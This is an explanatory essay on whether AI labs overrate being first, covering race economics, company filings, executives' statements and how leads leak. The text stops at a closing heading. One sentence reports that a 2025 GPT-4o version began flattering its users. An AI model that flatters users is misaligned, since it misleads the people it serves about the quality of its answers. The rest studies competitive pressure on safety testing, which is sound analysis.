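# Whether AI labs overrate being first, and what that does to safety testing

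## What being first means and how it could weaken safety testing

A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, build AI models that are the most capable yet or close to it. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose DeepMind laboratory makes Gemini. A lab's lead is how far it is ahead of the next one, measured in months or on some scale of capability.

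Safety testing means checking a new model for dangerous abilities (such as helping someone build a biological weapon), openings to misuse, and unintended behaviour before a lab releases it or lets its own staff use it widely. These checks take time, so a lab in a hurry can do fewer of them. A common explanation for the hurry is that the people who run and finance the labs expect whichever company reaches some new capability first to win lasting dominance. If they are wrong, the labs are taking risks for a reward that does not exist, and everybody else carries part of the risk. Better information about the market will not slow the labs down if the expectation is correct.

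*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 AI experts, includes "competitive dynamics" among its risks, meaning that developers race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. One anonymous respondent expected firms to release models even when they understood internally that outsized harms were probable. The respondent wrote that car makers and chemical companies had behaved that way before, and that the pressure would be stronger in AI "given the winner-take-all dynamics", in which the first or best competitor gets nearly all the reward. The respondent assumed that AI is such a contest, and the argument for stronger pressure depends on whether it is.

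### Four things a lab might win

First-mover advantage is the extra profit, market share or power a firm gets from arriving before its rivals. In discussions of AI, the phrase covers at least four benefits.

Being first can bring lasting market share, because customers who sign up early may stay to avoid the money, time and disruption involved in changing supplier. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists market share among the rewards of arriving first, along with talent, data and influence over industry standards.

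Extra revenue is a more modest payoff. The lab with the best model can charge more or sell more until a rival matches it. This payoff doesn't require a lasting lead, so an executive who accepts that leads fade within months can still want the next lead.

Being first may also make it easier to raise capital and hire talent, but this benefit is harder to measure. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut in November 2026, the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Nobody can separate how much of that sum investors paid for Anthropic's position relative to other labs from how much they paid for its sales. But a lab can spend such money on computing power and researchers for its next model, so a short lead could help fund a longer one.

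The largest payoff from being first would be a lead that rivals can never close. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, models how this could happen with artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. One route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces more capable AI. A lead could also grow without it, through data from a widely used model that its maker can use to improve it, or through profits that pay for infrastructure followers cannot afford. In some of RAND's simulations, which cover a wide range of assumptions, early leads shrink because technology spreads and capital is slow to build up. In the rest, feedback passes a threshold and even a modest lead compounds into extreme dominance.

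Evidence about one of these payoffs may have little bearing on another. A record of rivals catching up within months is strong evidence that being first doesn't bring lasting market share. It is much weaker evidence against a permanent lead, because people who expect such a lead think it will come from systems that don't exist yet.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives another, non-commercial motive for being first in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that a company that sets a good example on safety draws its rivals into a "Race to the Top", and that it has more influence over them if it is in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that a lab can do this from second place or joint first. Amodei concedes this in a footnote, though he thinks the effect is weaker from there. Since both accept that a lab can influence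 its rivals without being the sole leader, this motive is a weak reason to rush.

### What testing costs

Safety testing takes money, for staff, computing power and research, and it takes calendar time, which more money cannot always shorten. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed a minimum wait set by law. A developer would file a fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor, and could then use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days, ten at first and perhaps ninety later. The wait might have to grow because more capable models have faults that short tests rarely reveal, for example in long tasks, in the use of memory, or when many copies work together. When testers find a fault, the developers also have to fix it and test again.

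It is uncertain how much a delay of some weeks harms a lab. In a recent case, Amodei announced on November 30, 2026 that Anthropic would postpone pretraining, the first long stage of building a model, from November to January for its next generation of models. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, which supports his claim. But he gave no dollar figure, and he has some interest in making his company's sacrifice look large.

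The delay would cost the lab less than six weeks of sales, because customers keep paying for the models they already have. The lab forgoes only what the new model would have added, plus whatever it loses to rivals in the meantime. An involuntary delay in June 2026 gives a rough check on this. The US government kept Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*. Anthropic clearly survived the absence, and five months later it made its record stock offering. This is only one case, and it is weak evidence because the government then restricted OpenAI's models too, which kept the rival from taking full advantage.

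Delay can also set a lab back before it releases a model to customers. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. If AI speeds up that research, each day of waiting postpones later models.

Customers reward only some safety work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) contrasts false statements by models with catastrophes. Models often state falsehoods as fact, and buyers notice, so a firm that fixed this would gain a substantial advantage over its competitors. Catastrophes are rare and highly uncertain, so money spent on preventing them brings no reliable advantage. Race pressure, a lab's incentive to move faster than it would if its rivals were not also moving, should therefore most affect the tests whose value customers cannot see.

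### The argument in four claims

The charge that labs overrate being first, and that safety testing suffers for it, combines four claims:

1. The people who run the labs believe that the payoff from being first is very large.
2. Their belief exceeds the truth.
3. The belief makes them cut safety testing.
4. Correcting the belief would restore the testing.

Any of these can be false while the others hold.

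AI executives may hurry because they fear being displaced, even if they have little faith in the rewards of being first. In December, Fortune (2025) described the "code red" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared inside the company as Google's Gemini gained on ChatGPT. It traced part of the urgency to Silicon Valley's old winner-takes-all battles, citing Netscape, the browser pioneer that Microsoft destroyed, and BlackBerry, whose handheld devices were eclipsed. Both were early leaders that lost, which would teach an executive who dwells on them that being early is no protection. Public statements are a poor guide to what executives believe, because a founder who tells investors that the winner will take all is also raising money.

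Whether labs overrate being first depends on what they expect to gain and how sure of it they must be to justify racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which is mainly about states, points out that the mere worry that a rival could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage might drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. A lab's leaders could think a permanent lead unlikely and still race for it if they thought the stakes were high enough, and it would be hard to show from market data that they were mistaken.

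Showing that labs' belief in the value of being first weakens their safety testing requires separate evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* states that rivals' announcements often lead labs to cut planned safety evaluations short, but this is a general statement rather than a measurement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) more cautiously says that competition may affect evaluation, safety margins and release timing, but that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can counteract this pressure, and that an analyst has to establish the effect in the particular setting.

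Finally, people might learn too late that being first matters less than they thought, or the wrong people might learn it. A lab that has stopped believing in a great prize may still have revenue targets to meet and rivals who still believe in it. Parekh wrote that when Amodei first called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI's growth so that safety work can keep up, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed by the same evening. Their quick agreement fits the idea that each is hurrying largely because of the others, but it is also easy to agree in public.

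### The size of the prize and the value of a month

A large prize does not by itself make a month of testing expensive. What matters to a lab deciding whether to test for another month is how much that month changes. In simple form:

$$\text{cost of a month's delay} = V \times \Delta q + R$$

Here *V* is the prize that depends on finishing ahead of rivals. Δ*q* is how much a month's delay lowers the lab's chance of finishing first, and *R* is what the lab loses from that delay even if its place in the race stays the same.

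Suppose the prize is $100 billion and the nearest rival is far behind, so a month's delay lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point. The contest then adds $1 billion to the cost of waiting. It adds the same amount if the prize is only $10 billion but the rivals are so close that a month's delay lowers the chance by ten points. An executive who overrates the prize tenfold may therefore test as thoroughly as one who judges it correctly, if the first has a comfortable lead and the second does not. Where *R* makes up most of the cost, correcting the executive's inflated *V* will change little. Formal models, such as the one in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), also separate the contest for the prize from other reasons to hurry.

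### The case that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, explained how competition between AI companies could reduce safety. Customers, liability law and regulation ordinarily give firms reasons to make safe products. The paper argues that these incentives are weaker in AI than in other industries because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm falls on third parties, and regulators struggle to measure the risk.

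Competition then makes matters worse. A company that spends less on safety in order to move faster improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals'. The rivals cut their own safety spending to recover. The companies end up roughly where they would have been had none of them cut, but with riskier systems. This race to the bottom can be an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm can gain by changing only its own.

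For two companies, Askell and colleagues write down when caution pays. Let *p* be the probability that a company gives to its rival being careful. The company expects *a* if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone cuts corners, and *d* if both do. Care is the rational choice when

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b > p\,c + (1-p)\,d$$

A big gap between winning and losing discourages care, because it increases the temptation to slip ahead of a careful rival (*c*) and makes it worse to be the only careful company (*b*). A close race also discourages care. The values of *b* and *c* are what the company expects, so a mistaken belief can create the problem, and the paper notes that correcting the belief can then solve it. If the beliefs are accurate, something else has to change. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early. According to the paper, the most plausible reason they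 do not race to the bottom is that regulation, liability and market forces make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

This argument assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage. Askell and colleagues say they are analyzing "more pessimistic scenarios" and grant that AI may offer no such advantage. A follower can borrow from the leader's research, and it enters the market knowing more about what customers want and what regulators will allow. If being first is worth little, labs gain less from speed and a race to the bottom is less likely.

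General research on business pioneers gives that doubt some support. In *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), Lieberman and Montgomery found that pioneers commonly gain market share, but that the evidence on profit is thinner and more mixed, and that pioneers' advantages usually decay. In one study they cite, pioneers were more profitable for 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Older studies had overstated pioneers' success by leaving out many that failed. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* reports that Golder and Tellis found in 1993 that nearly half of pioneers had failed and dropped out of researchers' samples. Later studies found that pioneers do best where markets and technology change slowly, and in AI both change quickly.

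Askell and colleagues also question whether the race has an end. Much discussion assumes a finish line, such as a system so far ahead that the contest is over, but they call the case for one speculative. AI development may instead be a perpetual race, in which companies keep competing to stay ahead. There would then be no single enormous prize, but companies would still have a reason to hurry, because they would gain from being ahead, especially when the gap is small. Repeated dealings would make cooperation easier, since a company that cuts corners could expect its rivals to retaliate later. But the race may not stay close. The paper cites research in which perpetual races tend to become dominated by one leader, and the further ahead that leader is, the less reason it has to sacrifice safety for speed.

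## The view that being first is decisive

Some of the people who run and finance AI labs think that one lab will eventually gain a lead nobody can catch. Anthropic came close to that view in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. American companies must file this form before they sell shares to the public, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", his phrase for recursive self-improvement. On his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

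Once a lab's models do its research, a rival that starts later could fall further behind each month, even if its staff work just as hard. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic has told investors its models already write a large and growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research".

But a lab can expect to lose without automated research and still not expect to win by automating first. A supermarket that refused to install barcode scanners would have lost to its competitors, yet the first chain to install them did not take over the grocery trade. If the leading labs all automate their research within a few months of each other, automation may only keep them in business.

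The form's purpose also affects how much weight the warning deserves. Lawyers list every danger they can think of in an S-1, because a company that warned its investors is harder to sue. By Nolan's count, about 94 of roughly 300 pages describe threats to the business, and almost any company would list losing to competitors. Linking that risk to self-improving AI is much less common. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic was trying to sound like as normal a company as possible, which would have led it to tone down its larger hopes.

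Anthropic was blunter in its private pitch to investors in 2023. TechCrunch, a technology news site, obtained the slides and reported on them that April. Anthropic planned to spend about $1 billion on a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and thought such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy. It predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

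This is the clearest claim of a permanent lead that any frontier lab is known to have made. But it refers to "companies", so it predicts a small group that nobody else can join. Those companies might compete closely for years, and being first among them might be worth little. Amodei himself estimates that the American frontier labs are still only a few months apart. The prediction is about the cycles after 2026, so it could still come true. It was also a convenient thing to tell investors in 2023, because it implied that they had to invest at once.

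### What other leaders have claimed

Sam Altman said in a 2019 interview that if OpenAI succeeded in building artificial general intelligence, it might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe". (A light cone is everything that a signal sent from here could ever reach.) He was explaining why OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and said that no single group of investors should own that much.

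Altman sounded more modest in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best and that anyone could download. He told Reddit users that OpenAI would keep making better models but would have less of a lead than in earlier years. The two statements are compatible because the first was about a system nobody had built and the second was about products already on sale.

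Other executives have defended their spending by arguing that building too little is riskier than building too much. Sundar Pichai, who heads Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". He explained that if Google built too many data centers, it could find other uses for them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in building too slowly and being unprepared if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) came early.

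This argument works even for someone who thinks an early breakthrough unlikely. Let *p* be the chance that AI advances so fast that a company which held back is shut out. Let *U* be what the company would then lose, and *W* what it wastes by building too much if the breakthrough doesn't come. Building pays when

$$p\,U > (1-p)\,W$$

Suppose being shut out would cost $2 trillion and overbuilding would waste $200 billion. Building then pays whenever *p* is above one in eleven, or about 9 percent. Zuckerberg's spending is therefore consistent with believing that he will probably waste the money. He and Pichai were also describing the danger of being left out, and a company that finished a close third would mostly escape it. Their argument is a much better reason to build a great deal than to release a model three weeks before a competitor does.

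Satya Nadella, who heads Microsoft, rejected the winner-take-all view for much of the market. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that corporate buyers want several suppliers and will not tolerate a single winner. Investors had once told him that Amazon had already won cloud computing, but Microsoft went on to build a very large cloud business. He accepted that one company can win a consumer market. Nadella also has an interest in this view, because Microsoft sells access to models from several labs and does better if no lab can dictate terms to it. Still, the heads of these companies do not all agree on how much being first is worth.

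### How a lead might last

Even without self-improving AI, a lead could last if something about the business kept rivals from catching up. The usual candidates are user data, switching costs and the expense of training.

The argument from data is that a lab with more users can improve its models faster. When a model fails, users rephrase the question, reject a suggested code change, or give up. A lab that records this can train its next model to avoid the same failures. The better model attracts more users, who generate more records, while a rival with fewer users learns more slowly. Anthropic seems well placed to benefit. Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, describes its customers as the earliest of early adopters, chiefly software engineers at start-ups and at the firms keenest on AI. Their work also produces clear feedback, because a program usually either runs or doesn't.

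The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright argued in *Harvard Business Review* in 2020 that whether such a loop protects a leader depends on how quickly extra data loses its value. If a product learns most of what it needs from its first users, a latecomer can soon collect enough data to match it. The leader keeps its advantage only if more data keeps improving the product and competitors cannot get similar data elsewhere. The millionth record of one common mistake improves a language model very little, though records of rare and difficult tasks could stay useful for longer.

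Labs also can't use much of the data, because they generally promise business customers not to train on their material without permission. Anthropic, for example, sells mostly to businesses. A competitor can also learn from the improved model through distillation, which means training its own model on the leader's outputs. User data probably helps a leader somewhat, but there is little sign that it keeps followers from catching up.

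Switching costs are a stronger candidate. A company that adopts a model writes instructions suited to the model's quirks, connects it to internal databases, puts it through a security review and trains staff to use it. Changing supplier means repeating much of that work. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, made this case for Anthropic in a June note to investors. It put the half-life of leads on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, at six to twelve months, which leaves between a quarter and a sixteenth of a lead after two years. It argued that switching costs do not wear away like that. If PitchBook is right, a lab could use a short technical lead to sign up customers and keep them after the lead is gone.

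Hobart adds that the attachment can grow, because some of the software that programmers write with Claude calls an AI model each time somebody runs it, as a trip planner or an email sorter might. The customer pays once to create the program and then keeps paying as people use it. The heaviest business users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, spend about twenty times as much a month as business customers who don't use it.

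However, Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, points out that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, which exposes the company to falling prices. Reuters, which saw the prospectus in September, reported that Anthropic had warned that many of its largest clients had no long-term contracts and could leave, and that two customers had supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue. Paying by usage does not prove that customers can leave easily, but an engineer can often switch a program to a different model by changing a few lines and testing the result, and AI coding tools are making larger conversions easier.

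According to Mowshowitz, customers disliked several of Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's Astra was impressing people. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144 percent to 45 percent. Revenue still rose by almost half in three months, so existing customers may well have been slow to leave. The slowdown does suggest that new business went to the better product, although Mowshowitz mentions that some people blame the season. Hobart thinks a lab's reputation follows either its best model or whichever good-enough model is cheapest. If so, a lab has to keep earning its customers.

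Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, found that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old. Many of the customers using these models had presumably upgraded from an older Claude model, so the figure does not show that customers readily switch between companies. But every upgrade gives customers a chance to test competitors' models, and Anthropic would have little to sell them if it stopped releasing better models.

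Switching costs also protect whichever company has the customers, which may not be the one that arrived first. OpenAI had the first hugely popular chatbot, but Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead in June, largely because it had focused early on business customers. Axios added that this lead could also be fleeting.

The remaining mechanism is the cost of training, on which Anthropic based its 2023 prediction. Each generation of models has cost several times as much to build as the one before. Only a lab with large revenue or generous investors can pay for the next generation, and the best model brings in both. After a few rounds, a lab that missed one generation can't afford to enter the next. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) applied the same logic to the stock market, saying that whichever of the two companies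 listed first would have an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centers and talent.

High costs keep out small companies, but not Google, which by June was planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion, or the other technology giants, which can pay for AI from older businesses. Hobart goes further and argues that high costs favour having several large firms. The biggest companies of recent decades often dominate a category alone because their products get more useful as more people join and because growth costs them little. An AI lab has to keep buying expensive equipment to grow. So do cloud computing companies, and three of them each have more than a tenth of the market. If AI follows that pattern, a lab gains a lot by getting into the leading group but not much more by being first within it.

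### What investors' money shows

Investors have put very high values on the leading labs. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion at the start of June 2026. At that point, investors had last valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to Fortune (2026). By October the press was reporting a price of $2 trillion for Anthropic's stock offering. *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) noted that the company sold its shares in November at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed.

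Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, concluded that the offering makes sense only to someone who believes Anthropic is about to win a race to a godlike superintelligence. He was responding to a Reuters report that Anthropic was betting on AI to transform the world economy more than industrialization, electricity and the internet had. Gruber took this to mean that Anthropic alone would transform the economy, but the claim was about AI as a whole, and the internet made many companies rich. He also relied on the company's heavy losses in 2025. Its operating losses had shrunk to under $1 billion in the first half of 2026, so investors no longer had to believe in something so unlikely to expect a profit.

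Two investors can agree on a price of $2 trillion for quite different reasons. One expects several labs to share a huge market. She thinks that together they will eventually earn $400 billion a year in profit and that Anthropic will get a fifth of it, or $80 billion. At 25 times yearly profit, a normal enough price for a successful technology company, Anthropic is worth $2 trillion. The other investor expects one lab to take everything. He thinks the winner will be worth $20 trillion and gives Anthropic a one-in-ten chance, which also comes to $2 trillion. (Both sums ignore the years of waiting, which would reduce them.)

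The second investor's view that one company will win everything is consistent with OpenAI's high valuation at the same time. If the winner will be worth $10 trillion, the June valuations imply a chance of nearly 10 percent for Anthropic and 8.5 percent for OpenAI, which leaves most of the probability for Google and the rest. Changes in the valuations would be more informative. If only one lab can win, good news for Anthropic should lower OpenAI's value, whereas in a shared and growing market the same news might raise both.

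Some investors estimate returns without considering a race. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates what a buyer at a $2 trillion valuation would earn over ten years if Anthropic had one more year of growth and then matched Alphabet's best decade. With revenue of about $193 billion in that first year, the buyer would earn 11 to 14 percent a year. With $82 billion, the return would be below the roughly 5 percent available on US government bonds. The comparison with Alphabet does not imply a single winner, because Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also grew enormous while Alphabet dominated web search.

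Contracts for computing power are better evidence of what a lab believes than share prices, because the lab has to pay even if it is wrong. Reuters put Anthropic's obligations for cloud services, computing and infrastructure at $518 billion in September. Mowshowitz put the company's compute commitments at about $800 billion in late October, and *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Register of nearly $1 trillion. Even the lowest figure exceeds seven years of Anthropic's revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's leaders must therefore expect a great deal of growth, but they need not expect to be the only winner. A lab also uses computing power to serve its customers, and if it expects many of them, it has to reserve that power years ahead. Amodei said in December 2025 that he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center.

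The behaviour of Anthropic's backers is harder to reconcile with a belief in one permanent winner. PitchBook lists Google and Amazon as Anthropic's largest shareholders and commercial partners, and Anthropic gets much of its computing power from companies that compete with it. If Google's leaders believed that the first lab to reach some threshold would permanently shut out the rest, they would be taking an extraordinary risk by supplying a rival only a few months away from them, although Google's stake in Anthropic would make up for part of the loss. Google looks more like a company that expects several labs to do well, or that doesn't know which will and wants a share in more than one.

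The beliefs of Anthropic's founders matter more for safety testing than those of its investors, who have little direct say over how long the company tests its models. Under the structure in Anthropic's filing, the seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, appoints most of the board. Investors can still put pressure on the company by selling their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay its staff in stock.

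### What executives wrote in private

Lawsuits have revealed some emails that executives did not write for investors or the public. These emails are better evidence of what the executives thought than their speeches and interviews.

Elon Musk, who now controls the AI company xAI, helped found OpenAI in 2015. In February 2016 he wrote to colleagues there that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if the lab won. In December 2018, after he had left OpenAI's board, he told its leaders that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, its chance of staying relevant beside Google was 0 percent, "not 1%". He wrote that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. Because Musk had nothing to sell in these messages, they suggest he sincerely thought a lead could be decisive.

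Musk was too pessimistic about how hard it would be to catch up. OpenAI raised $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, less than he had said it needed each year, and in November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which Google rushed to answer. His forecast allowed for a change in resources, and OpenAI got one, so events did not strictly refute it. But the lead that this well-informed insider had thought nearly impossible to overcome lasted about four years.

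Microsoft's investment in OpenAI had a similar origin. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Nadella and to Bill Gates, the company's co-founder, that he had become "very, very worried" after studying how far ahead Google was in training AI models, and that Microsoft was several years behind. The company announced the investment the next month. The email became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott treated Google's lead as a serious threat, and Microsoft spent heavily to catch up, but he did not suggest that whoever is ahead will win everything. The spending would have been pointless if Microsoft's leaders had thought Google's lead was already permanent.

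## The view that leads fade and the race is misdescribed

Google's lead, which had alarmed both Musk and Scott, depended partly on research that Google gave away. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) think AI competition usually goes this way. They argue that it has no finish line, and that knowledge leaks so quickly that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its rivals too. They add that AI products have few network effects, which arise when each new user makes a product more valuable to the others, as on a social network. Without these effects, a company that enters the market early has trouble keeping its customers.

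Arbel and Tokson are mainly answering American politicians who cite a race with China as a reason to regulate AI lightly. Their point about the finish line changes most when applied to companies. They write that one country can win such a race for good only by conquering the other or permanently disabling it. A lab, however, can leave the race for good through ordinary business, by going bankrupt or selling itself to a competitor. But the survivors still face newcomers. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, point out that Google was the obvious future monopolist in 2017, with the best research, plenty of money and enormous computing capacity, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

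The point about leaks applies even better to companies than to countries, because American labs hire from the same pool of researchers and no export controls apply between them. The point about network effects was already about companies.

The claim that there is no race does not apply to the AI labs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the US-China race for dominance largely a fiction. He adds that there is a real race to artificial general intelligence, mostly between American companies. For the labs, the dispute is therefore over how much the winner gets.

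### How a lead leaks

A lab gives its methods away when it publishes them, as Google did, but it can choose to stop publishing.

Open release gives away more, because anyone can download, run and build on an open-weight model. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's open-weight Llama. Meta then reportedly set up war rooms of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had made R1.

A copier can distill a leader's model without consent by posing as a customer and collecting the model's answers. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic documented campaigns by three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, that used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which a busy customer might produce, so the copying would have been hard to spot. Arbel and Tokson also mention that DeepSeek's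 V3 model repeatedly identifies itself as ChatGPT and reproduces GPT-4's jokes. This is weaker evidence of distillation, because a model can pick up such habits from the many ChatGPT answers on the web.

Researchers who change jobs take with them knowledge that outsiders can't get from a model's answers, such as which experiments failed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says, for example, that Anthropic was founded by researchers who left OpenAI because they were alarmed by how fast it was moving. Most American frontier labs are based in California, where they can't easily prevent such moves because state law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

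Spies may steal what labs don't sell or share. Arbel and Tokson know of at least one breach of a major AI company in which intruders stole proprietary data, and they think labs' defences are often too weak to stop skilled government hackers. American labs have much less reason to steal from one another, because courts could penalise them.

Even if a lab keeps all its methods secret, releasing a product shows its rivals that such a product can be built.

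### How DeepSeek followed OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, so it uses more computing power on each question. Researchers had long suspected that this would produce new abilities, but no one had shown that it worked on a large scale. OpenAI said little about its methods, but according to Arbel and Tokson, the release settled the main uncertainty, and competitors shifted their efforts to a goal they now knew was achievable. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which showed that the company had mastered the same approach.

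Knowing which method works can save a follower a lot of money. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to improve a model, each costs $50 million to test, and only one works. A lab that tries them in random order will need five or six attempts on average and spend about $275 million, while a follower that already knows which one works will spend $50 million.

DeepSeek showed a preview of R1 in November 2024, only two months after o1 appeared, so it may already have been working on the same idea. In that case R1 was partly an independent discovery, and OpenAI would soon have had a competitor even if nothing had leaked. OpenAI also announced o3, a stronger successor to o1, a month before R1 came out, so DeepSeek had roughly matched a model that was no longer OpenAI's best. A follower that takes four months to match every release stays four months behind for as long as the leader keeps improving.

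Arbel and Tokson think o1 also changed what labs competed on. Much of the American lead had depended on chips, data and the money to train very large models. o1's approach gave more weight to clever methods, where Chinese labs could innovate rather than only follow.

### Why AI may not be a natural monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two could. If *C* is the cost of producing a quantity, and *Q₁* and *Q₂* are the amounts that two firms would make, the condition is

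$$C(Q_1 + Q_2) < C(Q_1) + C(Q_2)$$

Railways are the standard example of a natural monopoly, because a second track between the same two towns costs a great deal and adds little. AI is similar in that training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman (2023), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that one or a few firms already dominated parts of the AI supply chain, and called for government action.

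Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the market. They cite speculation that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, cost about $1 billion to train, and compare this with roughly $5 billion a year to serve ChatGPT's users and revenue of more than $13 billion. A market that large has room for several firms that each pay to train their own models. The comparison somewhat understates a lab's costs, because a lab also pays for researchers and failed experiments. They acknowledge that frontier labs were losing money, which they attribute mainly to investment in research and growth.

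Goldstein and Salib also argue that the cost of entry keeps falling, citing an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. GPT-4 cost over $100 million, while DeepSeek reported just over $5 million for V3, a better model that came out 21 months later. The estimated rate explains only part of that drop, since it would have reduced $100 million to about $16 million in that time. DeepSeek's figure also leaves out the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure does too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million. Over six months, the same rate would cut a follower's costs by only about 40 percent, so their claim that matching the frontier after half a year is cheap has to depend on something else as well.

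That something is the way models improve with computing power. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's error falls very slowly as computing power (*X*) increases, roughly as

$$\text{error} \propto X^{-0.05}$$

A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would then have an error only about 12 percent higher. Goldstein and Salib infer that near-frontier models will stay cheap to make as long as this pattern holds.

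But a small difference in error can matter a lot to a customer. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake in about 37 percent of attempts. At 98 percent per step, it succeeds in only 13 percent. Customers who use AI for long tasks may therefore pay well for a model that is only slightly more accurate at each step.

Goldstein and Salib give little weight to the argument that more users mean more data and so a better model. Labs now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Engineers can build the well-designed problems and simulated environments this requires without any customers. Too much training on what users like can also do harm, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o started flattering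 users. Goldstein and Salib allow that user data could matter again if labs start training models on work that is hard to simulate, such as an electrician's.

Customers also want different things. Some prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's. Others use one model for code and another for mathematics, and may keep paying for both. Arbel and Tokson add that users care about cost, speed and reliability as well as intelligence, though they admit there are strong arguments on both sides about whether any lab will find a lasting way to protect its position.

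AI companies could still be very large. Goldstein and Salib imagine each of the four leading labs with yearly revenue of $10 trillion, after competition has pushed profit margins down to about 1 percent, like those of American grocery stores. Each lab would still earn $100 billion a year. Hardly any of that profit would depend on finishing ahead of the other three, so a lab would have a strong reason to stay in business but little reason to race.

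### Talk of a race as a cause of racing

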